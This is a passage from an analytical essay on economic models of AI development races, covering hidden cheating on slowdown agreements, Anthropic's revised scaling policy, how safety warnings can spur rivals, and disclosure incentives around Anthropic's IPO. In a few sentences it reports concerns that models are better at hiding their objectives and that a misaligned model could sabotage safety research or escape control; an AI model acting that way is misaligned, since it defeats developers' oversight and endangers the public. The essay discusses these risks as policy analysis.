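*L* × (1 − *g*) = 6 × ½ = 3 months of full-speed progress

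The rival then notices and goes to full speed too, but both are now moving at the same speed, so the gap never closes. The cheat earns higher profits from its lead until disaster strikes, if it does. With a lag of one month, the lead would have been only two weeks.

Whether this is tempting enough to break the agreement depends on how dangerous racing is. If racing is fairly safe, the firms race no matter how short the lag is. If it is very dangerous, they can keep the agreement even when they cannot see each other's work. At intermediate levels of danger, the agreement holds only if the lag is shorter than a critical length.

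Declaring an advance has the same effect as shortening the lag. A developer that cheated and admitted its advance after two months would keep a lead of one month instead of three, so the developers with the most hidden progress have the most to lose by declaring it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the lag, as METR's staff might have done at Anthropic.

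The model assumes that hidden AI models bring neither profit nor danger until they are released. Both assumptions are doubtful. A better internal model can make cheating more attractive by speeding up a firm's research, but it can also make cheating less attractive by doing damage before any customer uses it.

### More rivals

The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) describes a related model by its dean, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, with Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety, and the more firms there are, the larger the share each devotes to speed. Firms may keep racing even when the expected value of reaching human-level AI has become negative, because a catastrophe would hit them even if they dropped out, while staying in gives them a chance of winning. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma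 in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar result for two countries.

In the Chicago model, if one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. In Gan's model, when one company slows slightly, its rivals follow only if the prize is large enough compared with the rest of each company's business. It must be more than 3 times as large with three companies, and more than 15 times with five. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. A developer thinking of declaring would have to guess whether the prize in its market was large enough for rivals to follow.

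### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

Anthropic's first safety policy, published in September 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The policy always had an escape clause, which at first covered only extreme emergencies, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI. Anthropic later broadened the clause to cover cases where a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent safeguards. In version 3.0, published in February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause.

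Anthropic described a collective action problem in which, if one developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and more careful companies could no longer contribute to safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". It added that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

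The argument against slowing down alone is weaker than it sounds. In Gan's model, a company can slow down alone and do some good, though far less than a rule for all companies would. The claim about lost safety research also depends on the company making it being more careful than whoever would overtake it. Every developer can believe that about itself, and if they all do, none of them will slow down.

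Williams and Freund report another reason for the change. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached the higher thresholds, because they would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. This is unusually good evidence that developers face real pressure to delay declaring, since the company had good reason to deny it.

The timing also invites suspicion. On 10 February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only the more demanding one. In Anthropic's favor, it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it did some of the work that crossing the threshold would have required, though without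 declaring that the model had crossed it.

Critics replied that a promise to pause is most useful when competitors keep developing. Williams and Freund argue that an actual pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have prompted others to act together. Publishing a report that called the risk unacceptable while still selling the model would not have the same effect. They also think that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. On balance, though, they preferred an honest policy to a promise they never expected Anthropic to keep.

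Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that many outsiders now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would much interfere with its business plans. He also asked why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic could not. Anthropic had hoped in 2023 that its policy would start a "race to the top", and other developers adopted similar frameworks. They might well copy the retreat too.

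The new policy did reduce what Anthropic would lose by declaring. In version 3.0, its plans for the point at which AI greatly accelerates research included ambitious security projects, detailed records of its AI development and externally reviewed risk reports. Anthropic promised to pause only if it was clearly ahead, or if every close competitor had strong safeguards that Anthropic had yet to match. Less than nine months later, it declared that it had met the threshold. In the earlier invented example, reducing the developer's loss from 5 to 2 would lower its declaration point from 50% to 20%. But a declaration that triggers less action may also achieve less. If the developer's benefit also fell, from 10 to 4, its declaration point would stay at 50%.

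### When is a lead large enough to spend?

Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will hold back until its own safeguards are as good. It will also hold back if it has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. In that case the delay lasts until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic did not say how many months' lead would be significant, and warned that it would often lack the information to tell whether such conditions applied. A developer can't see its rivals' unreleased models, so one that wanted to avoid the duty could usually plead uncertainty.

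Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that a leading developer can pause without losing its lead if that lead is longer than the time safety work needs to catch up. If the leader's AI is two months of full-speed progress beyond what is safe, and safety work advances at half of full speed, the leader must pause for four months. A rival that starts six months behind will still be two months behind when the pause ends.

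If the rival is only three months behind, it catches up before the work is done, and the outcome depends on what it does next. If it pauses too, the leader has lost its lead but not fallen behind. If it keeps racing, the leader may be worse off for having slowed, though sometimes only slightly. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows until its rival catches up and then resumes racing has a payoff 1.5% lower than if it had never slowed. When the danger is great enough, the leader does better by slowing briefly even if its rival never slows.

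A developer may know how far its models' capabilities exceed what its safeguards can handle, but it has to guess how long fixing the safeguards will take and how far behind its rivals are.

### If rivals face the same danger

A lost lead matters less if rivals will soon hit the same problem and have to stop too. Rivals may even prefer to let someone else find the problem. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can either release an AI product at once or test it for a period first. Release shows for certain whether the product is safe, while tests catch a danger only some of the time.

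A small example with invented numbers shows why a firm might hold back. Suppose the two products are so alike that either both are safe or neither is, and there is a 25% chance that they are unsafe. A safe market is worth 1 in each of two periods. Unsafe products cost 5, shared between the firms that released them. If both firms release at once, each expects

0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.125

If one waits while the other goes first, the latecomer gets only 30% of the market in the second period, but it can stay out if the product proves unsafe:

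0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225

Waiting is better. If the chance of danger is only 20%, releasing at once is better, by 0.30 to 0.24.

A firm that wants to wait loses little by restricting its own product. But it may prefer to restrict it quietly, because a public declaration could also stop its rival from running the experiment.

When tests are good enough that firms learn little from each other's releases, similarity between their products has the opposite effect and makes a premature rush more likely. This is because being first is worth most if the rival's product will also turn out to be safe, since an unsafe rival would leave the market anyway. Choi and colleagues also assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm. That may be true of a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, but it would not be true of an AI system that had escaped human control, and competitors could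 not benefit from observing such a release.

### A delay of six weeks

Anthropic has since slowed down without an agreement. On 30 November 2026, 20 days after declaring that it had met its research acceleration threshold, it disclosed that it had postponed initial training of its next model from November until at least January. The delay of six weeks or more was meant to give it time to improve security, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

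So a developer can slow down alone, at least briefly. In Gan's model, if one of three evenly matched companies finishes six weeks late, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to 31%. The real loss could be smaller if Anthropic uses the computing power for other research in the meantime, or larger if AI progress keeps accelerating. Anthropic chose the length of the delay itself, and six weeks is much shorter than the years of near-standstill that Gan's common rule would require.

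## Why can a true warning speed up rivals or fail to convince them?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. Software companies learned from this that they had flaws to fix, and Anthropic's rivals that it had a model that could find them. Two weeks later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the announcement on the Core Memory podcast episode *The Great Reset At OpenAI* and called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) quotes the remark to show how a competitor may hear a safety warning as an advertisement for a technical advance.

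A rival that hears a warning may speed up its own work, or may decide the danger is exaggerated and ignore it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, news of an advance helped developers keep an agreement to go slowly. Without an agreement, the same news can lead rivals to speed up to catch the leader.

### Why silence should give a developer away

Economists have studied similar choices since the early 1980s, usually with a firm that knows its own worth and investors who don't. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that, under certain conditions, such a firm gains nothing by staying silent. Suppose firms' values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and each firm can prove its value for free. If all of them stayed silent, investors would value each at the average, 50. Every firm worth more than 50 would then disclose its value, and the average of the silent firms would drop to 25. Firms worth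 more than 25 would then disclose too, and this process, called unraveling, would continue until only the very worst had no reason to disclose.

AI doesn't work the same way. Unraveling would lead developers with reassuring test results to publish them, and everyone would take silence as a sign of bad results. This requires disclosure to be truthful and to place no burden on the firm, and outsiders must know that the firm has something to disclose. But outsiders seldom know what a developer has found in an unreleased model, and a developer that has found nothing can't easily prove it.

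Disclosure also costs something, and in 1983 Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost, such as an auditor's fee, to the analysis. Suijs (1999) works out the effect in *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent*. With a cost of 10 in the example above, only firms worth more than 20 disclose. Investors value the silent firms at 10 on average, which is what a firm worth 20 would have left after paying to disclose. At a cost of 50 or more, no firm discloses. In the lecture slides *Verrecchia (1983)*, Zhu explains that silence no longer reveals much because investors can't tell whether a firm has bad news or has good news that wasn't worth the expense of disclosing.

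Alfred Wagenhofer's 1990 model adds a rival that takes a hostile step, such as entering the firm's market, if it believes the firm is worth more than a certain amount. Firms may then hide news that is good enough to attract the rival but not good enough to outweigh the harm the rival would do. This works only if firms with bad news also stay silent, because otherwise the rival would take silence as a sign of success. Full disclosure is always a possible outcome of the model, while partial silence arises only for some values of the costs.

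Suijs finds that the two costs together can keep every firm silent, even when disclosure is cheap. Suppose disclosure costs 10, and the rival attacks any firm it believes is worth more than 55, which costs that firm 40. If all firms stay silent, investors value each at 50 and the rival doesn't attack. A firm worth 54 would be left with 44 if it disclosed. A firm worth 90 would also be attacked, leaving it with 40. Both would do better to stay silent and be valued at 50. Without the rival, four-fifths of these firms would disclose.

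### A warning with two audiences

Haotian Ding, of Renmin University of China, applies these ideas to an AI developer that has tested a new model. Ding keeps the cost of disclosure and the hostile rival but gives the developer a different reason to speak. The developer wants defenders to patch software or tighten access before an accident that would hurt it as well.

The developer can publish a warning only if the tests have produced verified evidence of a hazard, and even then it can stay silent. The developer may be advanced, meaning it has reached a technical milestone but a rival could still catch up, or less advanced. A warning proves the hazard without revealing whether the developer is advanced. The rival then either keeps to its schedule or chooses pursuit, which means speeding up its own work after learning that a competitor has advanced. It might bring forward a training run or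 move engineers and computing power to an urgent project.

The example below uses invented numbers.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | Share of verified hazards that belong to advanced developers | 0.6 |
| *u* | How likely the rival must think it that the developer is advanced before pursuit pays | 0.4 |
| K_H | Loss to an advanced developer if the rival speeds up | 4 |
| K_L | Loss to a less advanced developer if the rival speeds up | 2 |
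| *b* | What the developer gains by warning, before any costs | 2.8 |
| *k* | The developer's cost of verifying and publishing the evidence, which only it knows | 0 to *C* |
| *C* | The highest possible value of *k*, with all values up to it equally likely | 10 |
| *x* | Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | to be found |
| z_H, z_L | Shares of their hazards that advanced and less advanced developers report | to be found |

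The rival's break-even point, *u*, comes from its own gains and costs:

*u* = (*c* + *h* − v_L) ÷ (v_H − v_L)

Here v_H and v_L are what the rival gains by speeding up when the developer is advanced and when it is not, *c* is the cost of speeding up, and *h* is the extra risk of rushing once the hazard is confirmed. With v_H at 10, v_L at 0, *c* at 3 and *h* at 1, the rival breaks even at a 40% chance that the developer is advanced. Without *h*, it would break even at 30%, so confirming the hazard makes it more cautious. The rival speeds up only if the hint about the developer's progress outweighs this added danger.

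A developer with a hazard to report will do so if its cost *k* is below what it expects to gain, so

z_H = (*b* − K_H × *x*) ÷ *C*

z_L = (*b* − K_L × *x*) ÷ *C*

If no rival ever reacted, both kinds of developer would report 28% of their hazards, and 60% of warnings would come from advanced developers. That share is above the rival's break-even point of 40%, so the rival would want to speed up after every warning. But if it did, an advanced developer would lose 4 by warning and gain at most 2.8, so it would never warn. Every warning would then come from a less advanced developer, and the rival would gain nothing by speeding up.

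The stable outcome, or equilibrium, lies between these extremes. If *q* is no greater than *u*, the rival never speeds up. If *q* is greater, it does so with probability

*x* = *b* ÷ *b*†, up to a maximum of 1

*b*† = K_H + (1 − *q*) × *u* × (K_H − K_L) ÷ (*q* − *u*)

In the example, *b*† is 4 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 2 ÷ 0.2, or 5.6, so the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. Advanced developers report 8% of their hazards and less advanced ones report 18%. For every 1,000 hazards, advanced developers issue 48 warnings and less advanced ones issue 72. Exactly 40% of warnings therefore come from advanced developers, so the rival has no reason to change its behavior.

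The developers with the most advanced models are therefore the least likely to warn about them, even when they have the same evidence as less advanced developers. A developer whose cost *k* is 1 would warn if it were less advanced but say nothing if it were advanced. The rival knows this, so although it fully believes the hazard is real, it treats a voluntary warning as weaker evidence of progress than a hazard picked at random.

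A developer that finds a hazard can stay silent without arousing suspicion, because most silent developers have nothing to hide. If one test in five finds a hazard, about 18% of silent developers have found one, compared with 20% of all developers, so an outsider learns almost nothing from a developer's silence.

Ding's results change only a little if some rivals find it harder to speed up than others, perhaps because they have less spare computing power. Each rival then makes a definite choice, which is easier to imagine than a rival deciding whether to speed up as if by tossing a coin.

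### Paying developers to warn

Suppose a government tries to get more warnings by subsidizing them, which raises *b* from 2.8 to 4.2. Advanced developers now report 12% of their hazards and less advanced ones 27%, which amounts to 50% more warnings than before. But pursuit also rises, from 50% of warnings to 75%, so the number of times a rival speeds up more than doubles.

An official checking on the policy might not notice, because the warnings would be as accurate as before and 40% would still come from advanced developers. In the version with different kinds of rival, the share from advanced developers rises slightly, but by less than it would if rivals did not respond.

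Whether the extra warnings make anyone safer depends on how much defenders can do. Suppose a warning lets them cut the chance of an accident by 2.4 percentage points, while a rival that speeds up in response raises it by 4 points. A warning then reduces the risk on average only if the chance that the rival speeds up is below 2.4 ÷ 4, or 60%. At 50%, each warning removes an average of 0.4 points of risk, and at 75% it adds 0.6.

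Ding proves a more reassuring result for a developer whose only reward is a lower chance of an accident that would also hurt it. Such a developer has to spend resources verifying its evidence and may lose ground to the rival, so it would warn only if it expected the defenders' work to reduce the risk more than pursuit would increase it. Its warnings therefore reduce the risk on average, and nobody else needs to check its calculation.

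The guarantee fails when the developer gains something else by warning, such as a subsidy, favorable publicity or protection from regulators. It can also fail if a warning protects the developer's own customers while pursuit endangers other people. Altman's complaint matters because a developer that profits from the publicity may issue true warnings that leave everyone worse off.

Suppose that, in the example, 1.2 of the original 2.8 is the developer's own benefit from a safer world and 1.6 is the value of publicity. Without publicity, there would be fewer than half as many warnings, but they would prevent more accidents. The best outside reward is small, about 0.5. Ding finds that a modest reward helps when the developer has little to lose from an accident, and that any reward does harm when the developer has a lot to lose, assuming that pursuit adds more risk than defenders can remove.

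### Telling defenders in confidence

A confidential channel changes the outcome much more. Suppose a developer can report privately to defenders without the rival ever finding out. Fewer defenders hear about the hazard, so the report cuts the chance of an accident by only 1.6 points and is worth 2.4 to the developer instead of 2.8.

An advanced developer gains 0.4 more by going public than by reporting in confidence, but loses 4 if the rival speeds up. If the rival sped up after more than 10% of public warnings, every advanced developer would report in confidence, and the rival would have no reason to speed up after the public warnings that remained. If it sped up after fewer than 10%, every advanced developer would go public, and the rival would want to speed up. The rival therefore speeds up after 10% of public warnings, down from 50%.

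About half of the advanced developers that report do so publicly and half in confidence, while less advanced developers continue to report publicly. Advanced developers still issue 40% of public warnings. Reporting rises to 24% of hazards for advanced developers and 26% for the others, close to the 28% that both would report if rivals did not react.

The table gives the results for every 1,000 verified hazards, compared with a world in which nobody can warn.

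| Situation | Public warnings | Confidential reports | Times the rival speeds up | Change in accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside reward, *b* = 1.2 | 51 | none | 11 | −0.8 |
| Best outside reward, *b* = 1.68 | 72 | none | 22 | −0.9 |
| Original example, *b* = 2.8 | 120 | none | 60 | −0.5 |
| Subsidy, *b* = 4.2 | 180 | none | 135 | +1.1 |
| Law requires every hazard to be published | 1,000 | none | 1,000 | +16 |
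| *b* = 2.8 with a confidential channel | 173 | 75 | 17 | −4.7 |
| *b* = 4.2 with a confidential channel | 267 | 121 | 27 | −7.3 |

The subsidy that did harm on its own now helps, as long as it rewards both kinds of report equally. It then no longer affects the choice between them, so pursuit stays at 10% however large the subsidy is.

Compulsory publication does badly in this example because advanced developers can no longer withhold warnings. The rival knows that 60% of published hazards come from advanced developers, so it speeds up after every publication. This adds 4 points of risk per published hazard, and compulsory publication would reduce accidents only if defenders could remove more than 4 points with each warning.

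If a confidential channel were the only way to report and reached too few defenders, public warnings would be safer, even though they spur rivals on. It may also be difficult to keep a warning from rivals. Google was among the launch partners that Anthropic gave access to Mythos so that they could find and fix flaws, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Google needed the warning because it has a great deal of software to protect, but its DeepMind division is also one of Anthropic's main competitors.

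### When a warning does not start a chase

Reporting some hazards reveals little about who is ahead. If a researcher finds a way around the safeguards of every chatbot on the market, including old ones, a developer that reports it reveals nothing about its own progress. In the example, if advanced developers accounted for only 30% of hazards, the rival would never speed up and both kinds of developer would report 28%. The model therefore applies best to dangers that appear only in the most capable systems.

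The result also changes if the leader is too far ahead to catch. The rival then gains less by speeding up when the developer is advanced, so learning that it is behind discourages the rival. Advanced developers would therefore have more reason to warn than others. *The Effects of Disclosure Regulation of an Innovative Firm*, an older study of two competing producers, describes a similar effect, in which a firm discourages its competitor by revealing a large cost-saving innovation. But the competitor may also copy some of what the firm reveals, which encourages the competitor.

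*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds a similar split among states racing to build a dangerous military technology. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close may cut corners on safety to win. An earlier version, *Information Hazards in AI Races*, concludes that making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only when a small lead largely decides who wins.

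Ding's model has a second equilibrium, in which nobody warns because each developer expects the rival to treat any warning as a sign of great progress. It exists if the reward for warning is smaller than what even a less advanced developer would lose from pursuit, as with the reward of 1.2 in the table. Ding argues that this silence is fragile, because less advanced developers have the most to gain by breaking it and the rival should realize that. That last assumption is a strong one, because the rival would have to reason correctly about a kind of warning it had never seen.

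Even if a warning makes a rival want to hurry, the rival may not be able to. Frontier developers already seem to be going nearly as fast as they can, and computing power takes months or years to add. But a rival could still respond by moving people and chips from one project to another, which may be enough to develop a particular capability sooner.

### Warnings that rivals do not trust

In Ding's model, the rival always believes in the danger because the evidence is verified. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), drops that assumption. Its two competing labs each have a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

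One result is what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. Labs afraid of losing their place in the race set too high a risk threshold for acting, so even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action.

A simple example, with invented numbers and far less detail than the paper's model, shows how such a trap can work. A safety project costs each lab 2 and saves it 20 if the danger is real. A lab that acts alone loses another 6 by falling behind, while a lab that carries on when its rival stops gains 2. If both acted together, both would benefit once the chance of real danger passed 10%. But a lab whose rival is still racing won't act until that chance passes 40%, where the expected saving (20 × 0.4) equals the total loss of 8. A lab whose rival has already acted will join it once the chance passes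 20%.

As the evidence gets steadily worse, both labs keep racing at 15%, 25% and 35%, each waiting for the other. Just past 40%, one starts a safety project and the other follows at once. If later evidence lowers the chance to 30%, both continue their projects, although neither would have started at 30% on the way up. In this range, an outside push that got one lab to start would get both to start.

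The paper's other main result is that a lab that shows only its most alarming evidence, to make its warning seem more severe, can lead its rival to discount everything it shares. Milgrom, one of the economists behind the unraveling result, discusses a related problem in *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008), where a furnace salesman shows the buyer a chart on which one model costs less over its lifetime. A sensible buyer would wonder which charts the salesman did not show.

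Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a new kind of model is dangerous. A test indicates danger 90% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it is not. If a lab runs the test once and it indicates danger, the rival should raise its estimate to 50%. But suppose the lab runs ten such tests, all independent, and publishes only the most alarming result. At least one test would indicate danger 65% of the time even if there were none, so the rival should raise its estimate only to about 15%.

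An honest lab also loses credibility if it can't prove how many tests it ran. If the rival thinks half of all labs report only their worst results, the honest lab's single alarm raises the rival's estimate to 22%, when the evidence justifies 50%. In the previous example, the rival would start a safety project alone at 50% but not at 22%, which is well below its threshold.

The ICML paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence itself. It also assesses whether labs could manipulate current early warning systems to their advantage. Finally, it offers a simplified way to score warnings that starts from a published safety case for AI scheming, a structured argument that a model is not secretly working against its developers.

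This condition creates a problem when combined with Ding's model. A rival close enough to check a warning for itself is probably also close enough to catch up, so it has the most reason to speed up. A distant rival is less likely to speed up but has to take the warning on trust. Outside evaluators could ease the problem by confirming the evidence to rivals that can't reproduce it, but rivals that trusted the confirmation would also learn that the model is as capable as its developer claims.

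### What OpenAI did after the Mythos warning

Altman's remark shows that a rival's chief executive may suspect a commercial motive behind a safety warning, but not that OpenAI disbelieved the danger. Two days after the Mythos announcement, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been running an invitation-only program for its own most capable hacking tools since February. In September, the company said it would limit access to the advanced cyber features of its new Astra model because of hacking concerns (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*).

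The commercial motive is plausible too. Platformer reports that Anthropic gave its partners $100 million in credits for using Mythos, along with $4 million for open-source security. The credits paid for defensive work and also introduced some of the world's largest technology companies to Anthropic's product. But Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model. Epoch AI also later confirmed much of what Anthropic had said about the model's ability to exploit flaws, so the warning could be largely true even if it was also good publicity.

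It is less clear whether the announcement made OpenAI speed up. OpenAI expanded its restricted-access program a week later, but that program gives defenders better tools, which is not pursuit in Ding's sense. By 22 June an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a benchmark that measures whether AI agents can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). OpenAI had caught up with Anthropic on that benchmark within eleven weeks of the April announcement. It may have caught up anyway, and Ding acknowledges that public records can't settle the question.

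Ding's model also leaves out part of what OpenAI learned in April. Anthropic published benchmark results alongside its warning, so rivals could see how well Anthropic's AI model performed without having to infer it from the hazard. If they sped up, the benchmarks may have been the cause.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, is a clearer case of a developer reacting to a competitor's progress. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the problem within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere, which shows that a frontier developer can redirect its research quickly. But the rumors were about a success and involved no hazard that might have made OpenAI hesitate.

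Both accounts of AI warnings are mathematical models that have had little empirical testing. They show that true warnings could provoke rivals or fail to persuade them, but not how often either happens. Ding cites related evidence from Heinle and colleagues (2025), who found that ordinary companies' short-term earnings forecasts also reveal their long-term prospects and attract investment by rivals. But companies with better prospects had more reason to publish those forecasts, whereas Ding expects the most advanced AI developers to hold back.

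To test this properly, researchers would need to compare the dates of a rival's training runs with its plans from before the warning, but developers keep those plans secret. Researchers would also need a record of the hazards that developers found and did not report, perhaps from confidential logs held by an outside evaluator. A law that made voluntary publication compulsory would help, because Ding predicts that rivals will react more often to the same kind of finding when the developer had to publish it. Even then, researchers would have to check that developers had not responded to the law by running fewer tests.

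## Do market value and legal liability reward silence?

A developer that declares a dangerous capability jump has to answer to its investors, and perhaps to a court, as well as watch its rivals. Roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and a record one-third of American wealth depends on the same shares, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. If a declaration cut AI-linked shares by a fifth and left all others unchanged, a fund tracking the whole market would lose about 8%.

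Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion, passing SpaceX's June record of $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, put the company's closing market value that day at $1.75 trillion. A 1% fall would erase $17.5 billion, slightly more than Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

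The company has also promised to spend far more than it earns. It has $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments and expects another $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The commitments alone equal about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic can pay only if it keeps growing fast, but its quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, as Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. It therefore can't easily leave its best model unsold for a year. It could afford a few weeks, since it had $131 billion on hand before the share sale, by Mowshowitz's (2026) count in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

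### One discovery, two kinds of news

A jump in a model's capabilities can raise a company's value, because the model can do more of the work that customers pay for, but admitting that the jump is dangerous can lower that value. The same test result often shows both the jump and the danger, and the company decides how much to publish about each.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model would add $100 billion to a company's value if the company could sell it freely, but only $40 billion if safety restrictions held it back. Investors who hear only that the model is very capable put the chance of restrictions at 10%. They value the model at

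0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = $94 billion

If the company adds that the model is dangerous, investors put the chance at 50%, and the value falls to

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = $70 billion

Admitting the danger costs shareholders $24 billion, so the company has a reason to announce the capability and play down the danger. Because its shares still rise if it announces both, a rise after a frank warning doesn't show that the warning cost shareholders nothing.

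In this example investors worry about restrictions rather than catastrophe, which is probably realistic. Someone who correctly bets on human extinction can't collect the winnings, and a shareholder who ignored the risk ends up no worse off than anyone else. Share prices should therefore respond much more to lost sales, lawsuits and new rules than to the risk of extinction. If so, a company loses little market value by warning of extinction without committing to anything, but it loses much more by declaring an emergency, because a declaration triggers action.

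### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's share-sale filing (S-1) became public on 26 October, and about 90 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. Anthropic conceded that its own safeguards were incomplete. It also wrote that its most capable models had shown abilities that could help people develop chemical or biological weapons.

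*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's admission that Claude models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. Models have become better at hiding their objectives, and Anthropic wrote that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It added that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

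Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the filing plays down the danger "quite a lot". He points out that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice (concerns "have been raised"). The sentence gives no probability, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put it above 10% within the next decade. Hubinger was worried about future systems and considered the risk from current models low, which partly excuses the filing's calmer tone.

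Mowshowitz also objects to how little Anthropic would give up for safety. As he reads it, the company will host outside evaluators on its own, but will pace its development only if the whole industry does. It presents "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as its core business plan, and tells investors it will lose to rivals without it. An earlier draft had also warned of unclear returns on safety spending and stressed the need to keep releasing models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).

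On 1 June, Anthropic confidentially submitted its first draft of the filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Three days later, as the Miami Herald noted, it published a report that warned of self-improving AI and urged the world to keep open the option of a pause. The safety campaigner Max Tegmark accused the company of warning about self-improvement in public while boasting of it to investors as a "competitive advantage", as quoted in Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026).

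Anthropic did, however, warn prospective investors about extinction in a document for which it is legally liable. Few companies have told investors that their own product might contribute to human extinction. But long risk sections also protect the company, because investors who lose money after a clear warning have a weaker case in court, so the section's length is better evidence of careful legal work than of candor. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company wrote little about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI companies should publish a second prospectus for the public.

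Five weeks after the filing, Anthropic disclosed that it had postponed training its next model without waiting for the rest of the industry, which supports Mowshowitz on one point. Either Anthropic had been more willing to slow down than it told investors in October, or it changed its mind in November. In the filing, as in the invented example, the company was fairly open about the worst that could happen and more guarded about what it would give up to prevent it.

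### Do managers sit on bad news?

Accounting researchers have studied whether managers at ordinary companies withhold bad news, which is hard to measure because outsiders can't see what managers know but haven't disclosed. *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?* (Kothari, Shu and Wysocki, 2009) gets around this problem by comparing how share prices move when companies disclose good and bad news.

Suppose a company has one development a month, good or bad, each worth 2% of its share price. If its managers publish everything at once, each announcement moves the price by 2%. If they publish good news immediately but let three months of bad news pile up, good announcements raise the price by 2% and bad ones cut it by 6%. The gap grows if managers also leak good news, because investors have already reacted to part of it before the announcement.

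As Kothari and colleagues expected, share prices fell more on bad news than they rose on good news. They concluded that managers on average delay bad news. This evidence is indirect, since bad developments might be larger than good ones, or investors might react to them more strongly.

Other studies had reached conflicting results, and Bao, Kim and colleagues (2019) tried to measure the hidden news itself in *Do Managers Disclose or Withhold Bad News?*. They used short sellers, who profit when a share price falls and often research a company closely before betting against it. More short selling than ordinary factors explain suggests that something is wrong inside the company. The more of this unexplained short selling there was, the less bad news managers disclosed in their earnings guidance and reports of significant events. Short sellers might simply prefer to target secretive companies,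 but the result agrees with the earlier one, which came from a quite different method.

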